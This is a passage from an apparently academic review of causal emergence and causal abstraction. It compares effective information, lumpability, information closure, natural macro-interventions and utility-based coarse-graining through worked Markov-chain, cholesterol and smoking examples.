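When states 1 and 2 are merged, an intervention on the group is ambiguous because the chance of leaving is 0 from state 1 and 1/2 from state 2. But the systems that stay always divide evenly between the two states, so the even mix that the coarse model assumes is also the real one. The probability of staying in the group for two coarse steps is 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625, and coarse-graining two micro steps gives the same number. Agreement over time is therefore weaker than interventional consistency. It shows that the average is right for systems that start from an even mix, but not that every way of setting the macro-variable has the same effect.

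### A consistent grouping that loses information

The score and the test also disagree in the opposite direction. Suppose a system has two bits, and each keeps its value at every step. Each of the four joint states (00, 01, 10 and 11) then maps to itself, so EI is 2 bits, the maximum for four states.

Tracking only the first bit merges 00 with 01 and 10 with 11. This macro-variable passes the intervention test. Setting the first bit to 1 makes it 1 at the next step, whatever the second bit is, and the order of coarse-graining and skipping steps makes no difference. But EI falls from 2 bits to 1. Under the 2013 theory this is causal reduction, and only the description with both bits has causal power. The newer score is 1 at both levels, so by that measure the coarser description contributes nothing.

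How well the first bit scores by comparison depends on what else the modeller includes. If the system were the first bit alone, its EI of 1 bit would be the highest possible score. Adding nineteen unrelated bits would raise the micro score to 20 bits and make the first bit look like a very poor description. The intervention test gives the same answer in every case.

Hoel could reply that the theory is meant to find the best model of the whole system, and that the winning model still contains the first bit as one of its parts. This is fair, but it doesn't cover every consistent macro-variable. Whether the two bits are equal also stays the same from one step to the next, and it is not part of the winning model.

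The intervention test is also of limited help in this example. Since every state stays where it is, all 15 groupings of the four states are consistent, including the one that puts them all together and predicts nothing. The test eliminates misleading macro-variables but doesn't rank the ones that remain. An information score always produces a ranking, which is part of its appeal.

### Aaronson's objection and Hoel's answer

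Aaronson's 2017 objection concerns the second average, over macro-states, and applies even to unambiguous groupings. As the original four-state example showed, a uniform choice among macro-states need not be uniform among micro-states, so the scores of the two levels can come from different experiments.

Aaronson calls this a normalisation issue and proposes deriving the macro distribution by coarse-graining the micro one. The macro level could then never score higher, because the micro-state determines the macro-state, so the macro-state can't be more informative about the future. This is a case of the data processing inequality, the theorem that processing a signal cannot add information about its source.

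Aaronson's rule changes the ranking in the modified four-state system. If the experimenter chooses each micro-state a quarter of the time, the ambiguous grouping {1,2,3}, {4} scores 0.558 bits. The consistent grouping {1,2}, {3}, {4} scores 0.711 bits, the same as the micro level, because the distinction between states 1 and 2 carries no information about what happens next. So the change of distribution had put the ambiguous grouping ahead. But the rule doesn't test consistency. With the two copying bits, it would still give the first bit a score of 1 and the whole system a score of 2.

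Hoel replies in *a primer on causal emergence* that each level should have its own uniform distribution, as in a randomised trial that gives each treatment to an equal share of the patients. To test whether a light switch controls a bulb, an experimenter sets it to "up" and "down" equally often. Under Aaronson's rule, the experimenter would have to weight each position by the number of atomic arrangements that correspond to it. The strength of the connection would then depend on irrelevant facts about atoms.

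This seems right as a description of how people run experiments, but it also counts against Hoel's own definition of a macro-intervention. That definition weights every micro-state in the group equally, so the resulting average also depends on the number of micro-states, as dividing state 1 into ten showed. The problem doesn't arise for a light switch, because practically every arrangement of atoms that counts as "up" turns on the bulb. Hoel's reply therefore fails for ambiguous groupings, though it works for consistent ones, where nobody needs to count micro-states.

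Hoel also argues from macro-models that leave something out. Suppose the micro level has elements A, B, C and D, and the macro level omits D. Hoel says that a fair comparison by Aaronson's standard would require omitting D from the micro level too, which would make the two levels the same. This argument is weaker, because Aaronson asks only that the macro distribution follow from the micro one. If each element is either on or off, a uniform choice among the 16 states of all four elements already gives a uniform choice among the 8 states of A, B and C.

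Hoel also argues that using the macro distribution at the micro level would turn the micro-model into a macro-model, so a critic must either accept different distributions or give up comparing levels. Aaronson read Hoel's five-page reply and did not change position. Neither side has made a mathematical mistake. Aaronson is asking how much someone can learn about the future from a given experiment, and more detail never reduces that amount. Hoel is asking how well a set of alternatives works when an experimenter tries each one equally often, so the number of alternatives affects the answer. Hoel's question is reasonable, but a higher macro score doesn't show that the macro level contains causal information that the micro level lacks.

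### Do other measures of causation avoid the problem?

In the same reply, Hoel says a stronger criticism than Aaronson's would be that nobody has proved EI is the only good measure of causation, so causal emergence might be a quirk of EI. Comolatti and Hoel examine this in *Consilience in Causation* by comparing about a dozen measures from philosophy, psychology, statistics and other fields.

Most of these measures combine sufficiency (s) and necessity (n), the same two quantities that Hoel's newer score starts from. The measures include:

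- Ellery Eells's measure, s + n − 1, which is how much the cause raises the probability of the effect
- a version of David Lewis's measure, (s + n − 1)/s
- Patricia Cheng's "causal power", (s + n − 1)/n
- I. J. Good's measure, log₂(n/(1 − s)).

Judea Pearl later derived three of these measures in a different way. Comolatti and Hoel take such rediscoveries as a sign that the measures capture something real. The rediscoveries also mean that the dozen measures are not a dozen independent pieces of evidence.

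Necessity depends on which other causes count as alternatives and how often each one occurs. Comolatti and Hoel therefore try three distributions over the alternatives. The first is uniform, which they admit can lead to absurdity. If your friend forgets to water your plant and it dies, a uniform distribution treats the Queen of England's failure to water it the same as your friend's. The second is the observational distribution, the long-run frequency of each state when nobody intervenes. Under this distribution, a system that has settled into one state appears to contain no causation. They prefer the third, a local distribution that includes only states that differ from the actual one in a few binary digits.

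The main model has 16 states in two groups of eight. Every state moves to some state in the opposite group, and versions of the model differ in how random these moves are and how often they converge on the same target. The macro-model alternates between the two groups. All the measures showed causal emergence in some cases, mostly when the micro level was noisy or many states shared a target.

A calculation with Eells's measure shows that such a gain comes from asking about a broader effect, namely which group comes next rather than which state. Suppose 16 states are split into two groups of eight, and each state is equally likely to move to any of the eight states in the opposite group. The chance of reaching one particular target is 1/8 from a given state and about 0.058 on average from the other 15, a difference of only 0.067. At the macro level, each group always leads to the opposite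 group and never to itself, so the difference is 1. This gain does not come from the mismatch that Aaronson criticised, because the uniform distribution over the 16 states is also uniform over the two groups.

The one exception was EI calculated with the observational distribution, which equals ordinary mutual information and showed no emergence on average. This follows from Aaronson's argument, which also rules out an average gain in EI under the uniform distribution in this model, because the groups are the same size. In a version with groups of 13 and 3, all the measures showed some emergence. Comolatti and Hoel answer that mutual information is not a good measure of causation. For example, in a ring of elements that copy one another and are all in the same state, mutual information is zero even though every element controls the next.

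The study makes it unlikely that causal emergence is specific to EI. But it doesn't answer the objection about ambiguity, because its main model rules out ambiguity. All eight states in a group have the same macro-level effect, a move to the other group. Comolatti and Hoel say in *Consilience in Causation* that this allows them to "eschew" the question of consistency, and they cite Eberhardt and Lee only for the criticism of the uniform distribution.

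Their second model consists of noisy NAND gates, logic elements that tend to switch off only when all their inputs are on. With two gates, the macro-model separates the state in which both are on from the other three, which all tend to switch both gates on. If the noise is the same in each of those three states, they have identical effects. So this model doesn't test the objection either. The researchers also didn't search for the best grouping in either model, the step that leads to an ambiguous choice in the four-state system.

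No choice of measure could solve the problem at that step, because each measure uses the coarse transition matrix, which already contains the average. If states 1, 2 and 3 each had a 10% chance of moving to state 4, the intervention would be unambiguous, but the matrix for {1,2,3}, {4} would be the same. Any score that depends only on this matrix must therefore be the same for both systems, so a researcher has to go back to the micro-states to tell them apart. Changing the measure also doesn't address the philosopher Dewhurst's separate complaint that EI captures causal explanation and not new causal powers.

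### Using the natural mix of micro-states

If an average is unavoidable, perhaps it should use the proportions in which the micro-states really occur. Zhu and colleagues propose this for aggregates such as sales and employment, where they think unambiguous variables are too rare to be of practical use. They define a macro-intervention as a choice of macro-value together with a probability distribution over the micro-states that realise it. A *natural macro-intervention* keeps the existing proportions:

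P(micro-state | do(macro-value)) = P(micro-state | macro-value).

If there is no confounding at the micro level, the effect of a natural macro-intervention equals the observed probability, P(effect | macro-value). For medium total cholesterol, this is the observed heart disease rate of 0.61. A researcher can find this rate without knowing anything about HDL and LDL, as long as nothing confounds them with heart disease.

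Other ways of carrying out the intervention can make an unconfounded relationship look confounded, which Zhu and colleagues call paradoxical confounding. Their example has two identical shops, A and B, each selling two products whose sales vary independently. If the products cost £10 and £30 and their sales vary by equal amounts, an extra sale goes with £20 of extra revenue on average in both shops' records.

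Both owners now run an experiment on total sales. The owner of shop A changes the two products in their natural proportions and finds that an extra sale brings in £20, in agreement with the records. The owner of shop B leaves the first product alone and advertises the second until the total reaches its target. This owner finds that an extra sale brings in £30. When an experiment disagrees with the records, the usual explanation is a hidden common cause, but there is none here. For shop B,

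revenue = 30 × total sales − 20 × sales of the first product.

The last term behaves like an error term that is correlated with total sales in the records but not in the experiment. Eberhardt makes a similar point about arbitrarily chosen variables, where intervening on the variable also means intervening on its error term.

An experiment can also match observational data when the macro-variable is confounded underneath, so agreement between them doesn't rule out confounding. Suppose customers who buy a product at a reduced price also buy one at full price. The promotion then affects both full-price sales and total revenue, so it confounds them. Zhu and colleagues show that if the full prices differ enough, the owner can still change total full-price sales in a way that makes the experiment match the records, though this is impossible if all the full prices are equal.

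Natural interventions give a macro-variable a definite effect, but that effect depends on the population. Suppose high HDL and high LDL swapped frequencies in the cholesterol example, so that 40% of people had high HDL and 20% had high LDL. The natural effect of a medium total would fall from 0.61 to 0.29, even though the biology was the same. Zhu and colleagues accept this dependence on context as a consequence of using aggregates.

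Natural interventions may also be hard to carry out. Setting the sales of a thousand kinds of shampoo in their natural proportions means drawing a thousand targets from a joint distribution and meeting each one. Opening in a new country with similar customers might be easier, but that would raise all sales by the same percentage, which is a different intervention. If the shop normally sells 80 of the £10 product and 20 of the £30 product, its average price is £14, so each extra sale from the expansion brings in £14. The same macro-variable now has three effects, £14, £20 and £30, and only the £20 effect matches the records.

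Another problem arises when macro-variables form a chain in which A causes B and B causes C, because the natural mix for B may depend on the value of A. Zhu and colleagues show that this dependence makes no difference to C only if A carries no further information about C once we know B. The modified four-state system violates this condition, because the mix inside {1,2,3} depends on how long the system has been there.

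The mix eventually settles. Among systems that have stayed in {1,2,3} for a long time, about 41% are in state 3, and 12.3% leave at each step. A coarse model with these weights gives correct predictions over any number of steps for systems that have reached this mix. Using the natural mix therefore resolves the objection about skipping time steps, at least in this case, but not the objection about ambiguity, because a system put in state 1 still cannot move to state 4 at the next step.

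In some physical systems, the choice of mix causes no trouble. A gas in equilibrium has the same distribution over micro-states whether someone set its volume and pressure or only measured them. This distribution is uniform over the micro-states compatible with those values, and collisions between the particles restore it after a disturbance. In the cholesterol example, nothing restores the usual proportions of HDL and LDL after a drug changes one of them.

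## Can one criterion require both consistency and information gain?

Effective information (EI) can favour an ambiguous grouping, and even the useless grouping that puts every state in one class passes the intervention test. Several researchers have tried to combine a consistency test with a measure of improvement.

### Filtering first, scoring afterwards

*Causal Emergence 2.0* discards inconsistent groupings before it scores the rest. For each grouping, Hoel starts a random walker on every micro-state in turn. He then calculates the probability that the walker will be in each group after one to five steps, once from the micro matrix (p) and once from the coarse matrix (q). The Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of p × log₂(p/q) over the groups, measures the difference between the two forecasts and is zero only if they are identical. Any grouping whose total divergence is above zero fails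 this check of *dynamical consistency*.

In the modified four-state system, the grouping {1,2,3}, {4} fails at the first step. From state 1, the micro matrix gives a 100% chance of staying in the group and the coarse matrix gives 90%, a divergence of 0.15 bits. From state 3, the chances are 70% and 90%, a divergence of 0.22 bits. So the check removes the ambiguous grouping that EI had favoured. It keeps {1,2}, {3}, {4}, which scores 0.45 against the micro level's 0.36. The one-class grouping also passes, but its EI is 0.

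The check is a numerical version of an older condition called *lumpability*. A grouping is lumpable if, for any two states i and j in the same group and for every group B,

P(next state in B | i) = P(next state in B | j).

If this holds, the two forecasts agree at every later step. Otherwise, they differ at the first step for some walker, so the other four steps change only the size of the total. States in the same group can have different rows. For example, suppose eight states form two groups of four, and each state stays put with probability 0.7 and moves to each other member of its group with probability 0.1. All eight rows differ, but the grouping is lumpable.

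The choice of starting points matters more than the number of steps. Earlier work on causal emergence compared only the long-run distributions at the two levels. The grouping {1,2,3}, {4} would pass that comparison in the modified system, because under both matrices the system ends up in state 4 permanently.

Putting a walker on a state is an intervention that sets the whole system. Lumpability is therefore the same as interventional consistency when these are the only interventions and the matrix gives their true effects. Other interventions change the matrix. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) argues that a coarse causal model should also pass the lumpability test for every changed matrix. Suppose patients infected with strain A or strain B of a bacterium each have a 20% chance of recovering on any day. Grouping them as "ill" is lumpable. If an antibiotic raises the chance to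 80% for strain A only, the grouping can't predict the drug's effect.

Filtering the groupings first resolves the ambiguity, at least for systems with a known matrix. When the probabilities are estimated, though, a threshold of exactly zero would discard almost every useful grouping. Causal feature learning has to accept approximate equality for the same reason.

The score applied after the consistency filter is meant to measure whether a level adds anything to the system's causal workings. Hoel argues that consistency shows only that the level is a valid description. In one demonstration, Hoel takes the earlier system of two groups of four interchangeable states and gradually changes it until every state always leads back to itself. The grouping is consistent throughout, but its gain over the micro level falls from 0.67 to 0.52 halfway and to 0 at the end, even though setting the current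 group still fully determines the next one. A gain is therefore a reason to prefer a coarse level, but a poor condition for calling that level a cause.

### Levels that predict themselves

Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, use prediction instead of a score. Let X be the micro-level process and Z the macro-level process computed from it. The macro level has *information closure* if

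I(past of Z; future of Z) = I(past of X; future of Z)

for futures of every length, where the past includes the present. Someone who knows the whole micro-history then can't forecast the macro level any better than someone who knows only the macro-history.

Suppose the modified four-state system starts in state 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability. An observer who knows only the group has 0.47 bits of uncertainty about whether the system will leave that group at the next step, while one who knows the exact state has 0.29 bits on average, so the grouping {1,2,3}, {4} is not closed. The three-state example from the previous section is *weakly* lumpable, meaning its coarse model stays accurate from one particular starting mix. It isn't closed either, because knowing the exact state still removes 0.31 bits of uncertainty about the next step.

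Rosas and colleagues also define *causal closure*. They group micro-histories that give the same forecast of the macro future, and group macro-histories the same way. The level is causally closed if the two sets of groups match one to one. They prove that this is equivalent to information closure. Both definitions are about forecasts, so the equivalence is less surprising than the names suggest. They acknowledge that closure guarantees nothing about interventions unless the micro-level description is complete, or equivalently, unless interventions leave its conditional probabilities unchanged.

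The barometer from the first section shows why. If a weather record contains only barometer readings and storms, and only whether a reading is low helps forecast them, then a coarser record that lists each reading as just "low" or "high" can be closed, even though holding the needle at "low" won't cause a storm.

Closure also covers only histories that actually occur. *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence* (Rosas, 2025) expresses closure as a zero average divergence between the micro and macro forecasts, and an average ignores cases with zero probability. If we wait long enough, the modified four-state system is certain to be in state 4. In a record that begins then, the partition {1,2,3}, {4} is closed because there is nothing left to predict, but setting the system to {1,2,3} would still be ambiguous.

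Even a complete record of a system that visits all its states can mislead. Suppose a pump repeatedly runs for two hours and rests for one. Its micro-states are "first hour", "second hour" and "resting", and its macro-states are "running" and "resting". The macro level is closed, because the recent record of running and resting is enough to determine which hour the pump is in. But someone who sets the pump to "running" might put it in the first hour, after which it keeps running, or in the second, after which it stops. The earlier record can't determine which, because the intervention interrupts the pump's usual cycle.

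These examples indicate when the observational condition is enough. Suppose the micro-level description is complete, the next micro-state depends only on the present one, and every micro-state occurs. Suppose also that the present macro-state contains everything in the macro-history that helps to predict the next one. Closure then means that all micro-states in the same group give the same probabilities for the next macro-state, which is lumpability. The macro-level is then consistent for interventions that set the state without changing the transition probabilities.

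### Closed levels that contain nothing

Information closure has the same trivial cases as the intervention test. A constant is closed, and so is pure noise, such as a series of coin tosses recorded alongside the system. Rosas and colleagues exclude these cases by building the smallest predictive model of each level, called an ε-machine. Each state of the machine is a group of histories with the same forecast. The machine for a constant or a series of coin tosses has only one state, which marks the level as trivial. Two exact copies of a process have the same machine, so they count as one level.

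This removes empty levels without any measure of gain, but it gives no way to choose among the rest. Rosas and colleagues don't intend it to. They arrange the remaining levels in a hierarchy and use it to describe which computations happen at which level.

Rosas traces many such hierarchies to symmetry. If a permutation of the states leaves all the transition probabilities unchanged, grouping the states it exchanges with one another gives a closed level. In the original four-state system, we can permute states 1, 2 and 3 freely, which gives {1,2,3}, {4}. Allowing only a swap of two of them gives a finer level, such as {1,2}, {3}, {4}. In the modified system, only the swap of states 1 and 2 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and it gives the one useful grouping that passes the intervention test. This strict symmetry guarantees closure but isn't necessary for it. If states 1, 2 and 3 all move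 to state 1, we can't exchange state 1 with the others, but the three still form a consistent group.

Rosas tested the idea on Hopfield networks, simple neural networks that settle into one of a set of stored patterns. The networks had 400 neurons and stored the letters G, J and R in every rotation and reflection. One symmetry-based level recorded only the evidence for each letter, and others also kept some information about its orientation. These levels predicted their own states 250 steps later substantially better than random groupings of the same size did. Rosas knew the symmetries in advance because they were built into the stored patterns, and finding them in an unfamiliar system would be harder.

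### Separating permission from improvement

In *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining*, Kaiwei Liu and Jiang Zhang make the two requirements separate parts of one definition. A coarse-graining shows emergence if it is admissible, is nontrivial and improves a stated attribute. An admissible coarse-graining preserves whatever structure the application needs, which could include lumpability. The attribute could be EI or any other property that can be better or worse. Because all the conditions must hold, a large gain can't make up for inconsistency.

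A coarse-graining is "nontrivial" as long as it does more than rename the states, so the one-class grouping qualifies. The definition excludes this grouping if the attribute is EI, because a one-class model scores 0, but not if the attribute is certainty about the next state, because the model would then get a perfect score. Liu and Zhang therefore need the admissibility rules to exclude the one-class grouping, and they say their general theory cannot supply those rules.

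They also allow approximate consistency. The *closure defect* is the largest distance between the coarse-grained micro forecast and the macro forecast across the starting states considered. A modeller sets a tolerance in advance and accepts groupings whose defect does not exceed it. For {1,2,3}, {4} in the modified four-state system, the largest error is for state 3, which has a 30% chance of leaving the group, while the macro forecast uses the group's average of 10%. The defect is therefore 0.2 if we measure distance by the difference in probability.

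The average matrix doesn't minimise the defect. A 15% chance of leaving, halfway between 0 and 30%, does, reducing it to 0.15. But it also reduces EI from 0.758 bits to 0.679, which is below the micro level's 0.711. With a tolerance of 0.2, both matrices are admissible, but the grouping shows emergence only with the average one. A modeller who uses a tolerance must therefore decide both how much error to accept and which coarse matrix to score.

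The choice of attribute can also change whether a coarse-graining passes. In one example without dynamics, Liu and Zhang turn an irregular 81-sided polygon into a nine-sided one by averaging its vertices in groups of nine. Its distance from dihedral symmetry, which involves reflections, falls from 0.53 to 0.04, but its distance from rotational symmetry rises from 7.16 to 7.84. The coarse-graining therefore passes if only dihedral symmetry counts, but not if both must improve. Liu and Zhang advise justifying the attribute and the constraints before looking for a favourable coarse-graining. This is sensible, since someone who chooses them afterwards can make almost any preferred level pass.

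### Charging for lost information

Another approach puts a price on lost detail. Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas (2022), in *Towards Computing an Optimal Abstraction for Structural Causal Models*, point out that a search for the lowest consistency error can end in a model with one variable and one value, whose error is zero. They propose to minimise

consistency error + λ × information loss,

where λ sets the price of lost information. To measure the loss, they take the coarse model's distribution, spread the probability of each macro-state evenly over its micro-states, and calculate how far the result is from the detailed model's distribution.

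Their detailed model contains stress, smoking and cancer, and 24% of people smoke. The coarse models below all drop stress, and the one-state model also drops smoking and cancer.

| Coarse model | Consistency error | Information loss |
|---|---|---|
| correct effect of smoking, 80% smoke | 0 | 0.44 |
| correct effect of smoking, 20% smoke | 0 | 0.24 |
| 80% smoke, both variables' labels swapped | 0.22 | 0.31 |
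| one state | 0 | 0.37 |

The first model predicts the effect of smoking correctly, but the one-state model beats it for any positive λ. It loses because it assumes far too many smokers, which raises its information loss without affecting its predictions about interventions. If λ is above about 1.7, the first model also loses to the one with swapped labels, which treats smokers as non-smokers and cancer as no cancer. The model with 20% smokers beats them all, so the formula works if the search can also adjust the share of smokers. But this measure of loss, which Zennaro and colleagues propose only tentatively, depends partly on the population and not just on cause and effect.

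*Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning* (Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas, 2023) measures the loss under interventions instead. For each intervention, it compares the detailed model's prediction with one obtained by coarse-graining the intervention, applying the coarse model and spreading the result evenly over the micro-states. The paper proves that this *interventional information loss* is never smaller than the consistency error, so a loss of zero guarantees consistency. The one-state model also no longer gets a zero automatically.

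This single criterion requires both properties, and it works well on the original four-state system. From state 1, the detour through {1,2,3}, {4} gives states 1, 2 and 3 a probability of 1/3 each, as in the detailed matrix, so the grouping loses nothing. But the criterion is too strict for the system of two bits that each keep their value. If a model tracks only the first bit, the detour from 00 gives 00 and 01 equal probability, although the system is certain to stay at 00. This counts as a loss, even though the first bit is a perfectly consistent macro-variable. The detailed model always has zero loss, so the measure never gives a reason to prefer a coarser one. The modeller has to supply that reason, for example by limiting the number of states.

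Zennaro and colleagues also show that minimising the two errors can produce different models. In a simulation, they built two coarse models of the effect of smoking on health, one with the lowest consistency error and one with the lowest interventional information loss. For smokers, the first model gave a probability of 0.797 for its coarse health index, the same as the detailed model. The second gave 0.799, but the detailed model, coarse-grained in the same way, gave 0.681. The researchers then replaced part of the detailed model with each coarse model in turn and predicted car accidents among smokers. The correct probability was 0.766, and the second model came closer, predicting 0.680 while the first predicted 0.341.

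## Does the right macro-variable depend on what it is for?

A doctor choosing a treatment and an insurer setting a premium may need to group the same patients differently. Causal feature learning (CFL) gives them both the same grouping, because it considers only the probabilities of the effects. Kinney and Watson argue that CFL therefore draws some distinctions that a decision-maker should ignore and misses others that they need.

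### Grouping by expected utility

Their example is a person deciding whether to smoke, and which brand. With their invented figures, the chances of dying at each age are:

| Choice | Before 50 | 50–69 | 70–89 | 90 or later | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marlboro | 0.026 | 0.25 | 0.698 | 0.026 | 1,772 |
| another brand | 0.024 | 0.25 | 0.702 | 0.024 | 1,729 |
| no smoking | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.948 | 0.001 | 1,947 |

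To get the last column, the person gives every combination of choice and age at death a number for how desirable it is. Dying before 50 is worth about −1,000, dying between 50 and 69 about 1,000, and dying later about 2,000. Smoking adds a little to each number, and Marlboro adds more than other brands. The expected utility of a choice c is then

EU(c) = sum, over effects e, of u(c, e) × P(e | do(c)),

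where u is the desirability.

CFL keeps Marlboro apart from the other brands because their effects, 0.026 and 0.024, are not equal. Kinney and Watson instead group two choices together if both have the highest available expected utility or if neither does. Here the highest is 1,947, and neither kind of smoking reaches it, so the brands merge, leaving a variable with two values, smoking and not smoking. The person loses nothing from the merger because the best choice is still available.

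This condition never gives more than two classes, the best choices and all the rest. It merges the brands because both are worse than not smoking, not because they are similar, and it would put drinking poison in the same class. Someone who cannot give up smoking might want to know that Marlboro scores 43 more than the other brands, but the grouping hides this. If the complaint is only that 0.026 and 0.024 are practically the same, a tolerance for small differences would address it without merging everything except the best choices.

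Kinney and Watson also criticize how CFL merges effects. Under each choice, dying before 50 is as likely as dying at 90 or later, so CFL merges the two into one odd outcome. Kinney and Watson merge two effects only if they are equally desirable whatever the choice, so they keep these two separate. Their rule gives more natural categories, but CFL's merger would not lead to a worse decision. For a Marlboro smoker, the merged outcome has a probability of 0.052 and an average desirability of 600, and the expected utility is still 1,772. No choice changes the relative probability of early and late death, so the person loses no control by ignoring the difference.

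### Different effects, same act

In the smoking example the states are the options themselves. Often a decision-maker instead finds a system in some state and has to respond. Suppose a treatment halves anyone's chance of heart disease in the first version of the cholesterol example. If we count the harm of heart disease as 100, the treatment is worth 50 times the patient's untreated chance of it. A doctor should treat whenever this benefit exceeds the harm of the side effects:

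| High cholesterol | Untreated chance | Benefit of treatment | If side effects cost 10 | If side effects cost 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither kind | 0.4 | 20 | treat | treat |
| both kinds | 0.3 | 15 | treat | don't treat |
| LDL only | 0.8 | 40 | treat | treat |
| HDL only | 0.1 | 5 | don't treat | don't treat |

When side effects carry a penalty of 10, patients with neither kind of cholesterol high and patients with both kinds high have different risks but need the same treatment. CFL separates these two groups, but the doctor can safely merge them. An insurer could not, because the difference between a risk of 0.4 and a risk of 0.3 affects the premium. Total cholesterol still doesn't work for the doctor, because the patients with a medium total include both those who need treatment most and the only ones who don't need it.

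The merger stops being safe if side effects do 18 units of harm. The average chance of disease in the merged group is 0.386, so treatment appears to give 19.3 units of benefit and the doctor treats everyone. Each patient with both kinds high then receives 15 units of benefit for 18 units of harm. The merger becomes unsafe solely because the harm from side effects has changed, since everything about cholesterol and heart disease is the same as before.

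CFL's causal partition is still a sensible choice for a researcher who doesn't know who will use the results. If two states have the same effects, they have the same expected utility for everyone whose preferences concern only those effects. If their effects differ, some possible set of preferences makes one state better than the other. The causal partition is therefore the coarsest grouping that is safe for every such purpose.

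### Testing the pragmatic version

Kinney and Watson's algorithm, pragmatic causal feature learning, needs a utility for every observed pair of cause and effect, in addition to the usual data. It learns to predict utility from the cause, clusters the causes with similar predictions, and clusters the effects by their utilities alone. Experiments on each cluster of causes then show which cluster is best. Kinney and Watson also prove a counterpart of the Causal Coarsening Theorem for the algorithm.

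In a simulation with 10,000 samples, the cause and the effect could each be −2, −1, 1 or 2. CFL merged the causes −1 and 1, which had the same observed effects. The pragmatic algorithm kept them apart because their expected utilities were 4.5 and 7.5, and it merged −2 and 2, which both had an expected utility of 2.25. The simulation shows that each algorithm finds the grouping its definition implies, but the case for preferring the pragmatic grouping depends on the utilities.

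Kinney and Watson also reanalysed the El Niño maps for an imaginary agent who wants the sea to be 26 °C. They asked for four clusters of wind maps, but only one distinct pattern appeared, an extreme version of the westerly wind at the equator that accompanies El Niño. They infer that this agent strongly dislikes El Niño and cares little about other weather. The result depends heavily on their choice of utility function, which falls so steeply that water half a degree from 26 °C is about as bad as water three degrees from it. An agent who minded large deviations more than small ones might group the winds differently.

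They consider the objection that such an algorithm only repeats what the agent already cares about, and reply that scientific discovery always serves goals. A more direct answer is that an agent can't tell from its preferences alone which causes will satisfy them. An agent who likes water at 26 °C still has to learn from data which winds produce it.

### Choosing outcomes, interventions and their frequencies

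Purpose also matters in theories that don't involve utility. CFL always groups causes by how they influence a chosen effect, and adding effects can split the groups but never merge them. In the second version of the cholesterol example, if a researcher also studies the illness that depends on HDL, the three classes for heart disease become four, one for each micro-state. A macro-variable that works for every outcome may therefore be no coarser than the micro-variables.

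In an exact transformation, the modeller chooses the allowed interventions. Beckers and Halpern describe these as the interventions "we care about for some reason or other", such as those under our control. They also say it is partly subjective which differences count as inessential. In the modified four-state system, for example, the grouping {1,2,3}, {4} is ambiguous because only state 3 can lead directly to state 4. If nobody can put the system into state 3, every available way of setting {1,2,3} has the same effect at the next step. Strong abstraction leaves less room for choice because it derives the interventions from the map between states, but the modeller still has to choose the map.

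Effective information (EI) depends on how often an experimenter makes each intervention. In the system of two bits that each keep their value, tracking only the first bit halves EI. But if the experimenter always holds the second bit at 0, EI is 1 bit whether we track both bits or only the first. Ignoring the second bit therefore loses something only if someone intends to change it.

*Consilience in Causation* accepts that assessing causation always involves some subjectivity, but denies that this subjectivity produces causal emergence, which appeared under all three of the paper's intervention distributions. This doesn't show that the same level would score highest under every distribution, because each model had only one macro level to compare with the micro level. Comolatti and Hoel also acknowledge that their preferred local distribution leaves open how close the alternatives should be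 to the actual state.

Once someone has chosen the outcome and the interventions, whether two states have the same effects is a matter of fact, so the answers are not arbitrary.

### Better explanations or new causal powers?

Dewhurst (2020), in *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, argues that EI supports only *epistemic* emergence, in which a coarse description helps people explain and predict. *Ontological* emergence would mean that the coarse level has new properties or causal powers.

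The argument starts from the philosopher James Woodward's view of causation, which underlies EI. On this view, a cause is something we can intervene on to change an effect. Dewhurst sees this as an account of how scientists explain things and doubts that it can show that new causal powers exist. When we merge several unpredictable states, EI rises because we have agreed to treat their outcomes as equivalent. Our interventions then produce the outcome we want more reliably, but only because we have broadened what counts as that outcome.

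Dewhurst also argues that even if interventions did reveal causal powers, coarse-graining could not add causal power to a system, because it changes only the description. Any intervention on a macro-variable also changes the micro-variables that realise it, so a micro-level process always accompanies the macro-level one. Someone who could track every micro-state could in principle make the same predictions and interventions.

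Dewhurst compares macro-variables to what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls *real patterns*, rather than concluding that they are fictions. Real patterns are regularities that a high-level description captures better than a detailed one. James Ladyman and Don Ross give a more exact definition. They count a pattern as real if it supports predictions from some physically possible point of view, encodes information about events more efficiently than a list of every detail, and is needed to track something about those events from that point of view.

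If the original four-state system starts in state 1, 2 or 3, listing its next 1,000 states takes about 1,585 bits. A single bit records that it is in one of those three states rather than in state 4, and this remains true at every later step. The saving is objective, but the shorter description doesn't help someone who needs to know which of the three states occurred. Dewhurst cites the philosopher Andersen, who also accepts that different interests can pick out different patterns. Dewhurst suggests that EI offers a formal way to find them.

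This comparison explains how a macro-variable can depend on our interests without being our invention. But it doesn't explain what makes one causal. Low barometer readings before storms also seem to form a real pattern, but they don't cause the storms.

Hoel's reply accepts that macro-states reduce to micro-states. *Causal Emergence 2.0* gives the example of a thermostat that reads 20 °C. The temperature was necessary for this reading, but the exact arrangement of particles in the room was not, because many other arrangements would have produced it. Someone could predict the reading from the particles, but Hoel argues that prediction is not causation, and that the gain in necessity exists only at the macro level.

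A complete model might still have no uncertainty for a macro level to reduce. Hoel's best answer to this objection is that even if all uncertainty came from incomplete models, only a model of the whole universe could remove it. Nobody could intervene on that model from outside, so it would contain no causation at any level.

This treats the levels alike, because claims about micro-level causes also depend on where someone draws the boundary of a system. It doesn't show that the macro level has powers that the micro level lacks. The two sides may also disagree less than they seem to. Comolatti and Hoel write that stronger causation at a macro level can mean more causal work, more information or a better explanation, depending on the measure. Dewhurst allows that if causation consists only of informational relations, the weak kind of emergence could count as ontological in a modest sense.

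### Beliefs and desires as macro-variables

Beckers and Halpern introduce their theory by asking whether a model of human behaviour in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions could be a faithful abstraction of a model in terms of neurons. They don't work this case out, but their definitions and the rival theories imply different requirements.

To test beliefs and desires with EI, researchers would need a transition matrix for the brain, and grouping neural states into beliefs and desires would have to score higher than the alternatives. *When the map is better than the territory* proposes measuring EI in ever-larger groups of neurons until the best scale appears. This would be a huge task because even 20 neurons that are each on or off have more than a million joint states. A high score also would not show whether different ways of producing the same desire had the same effects. The newer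 theory's consistency check would address that, but neither theory's score would show that the chosen states should be called "belief" and "desire".

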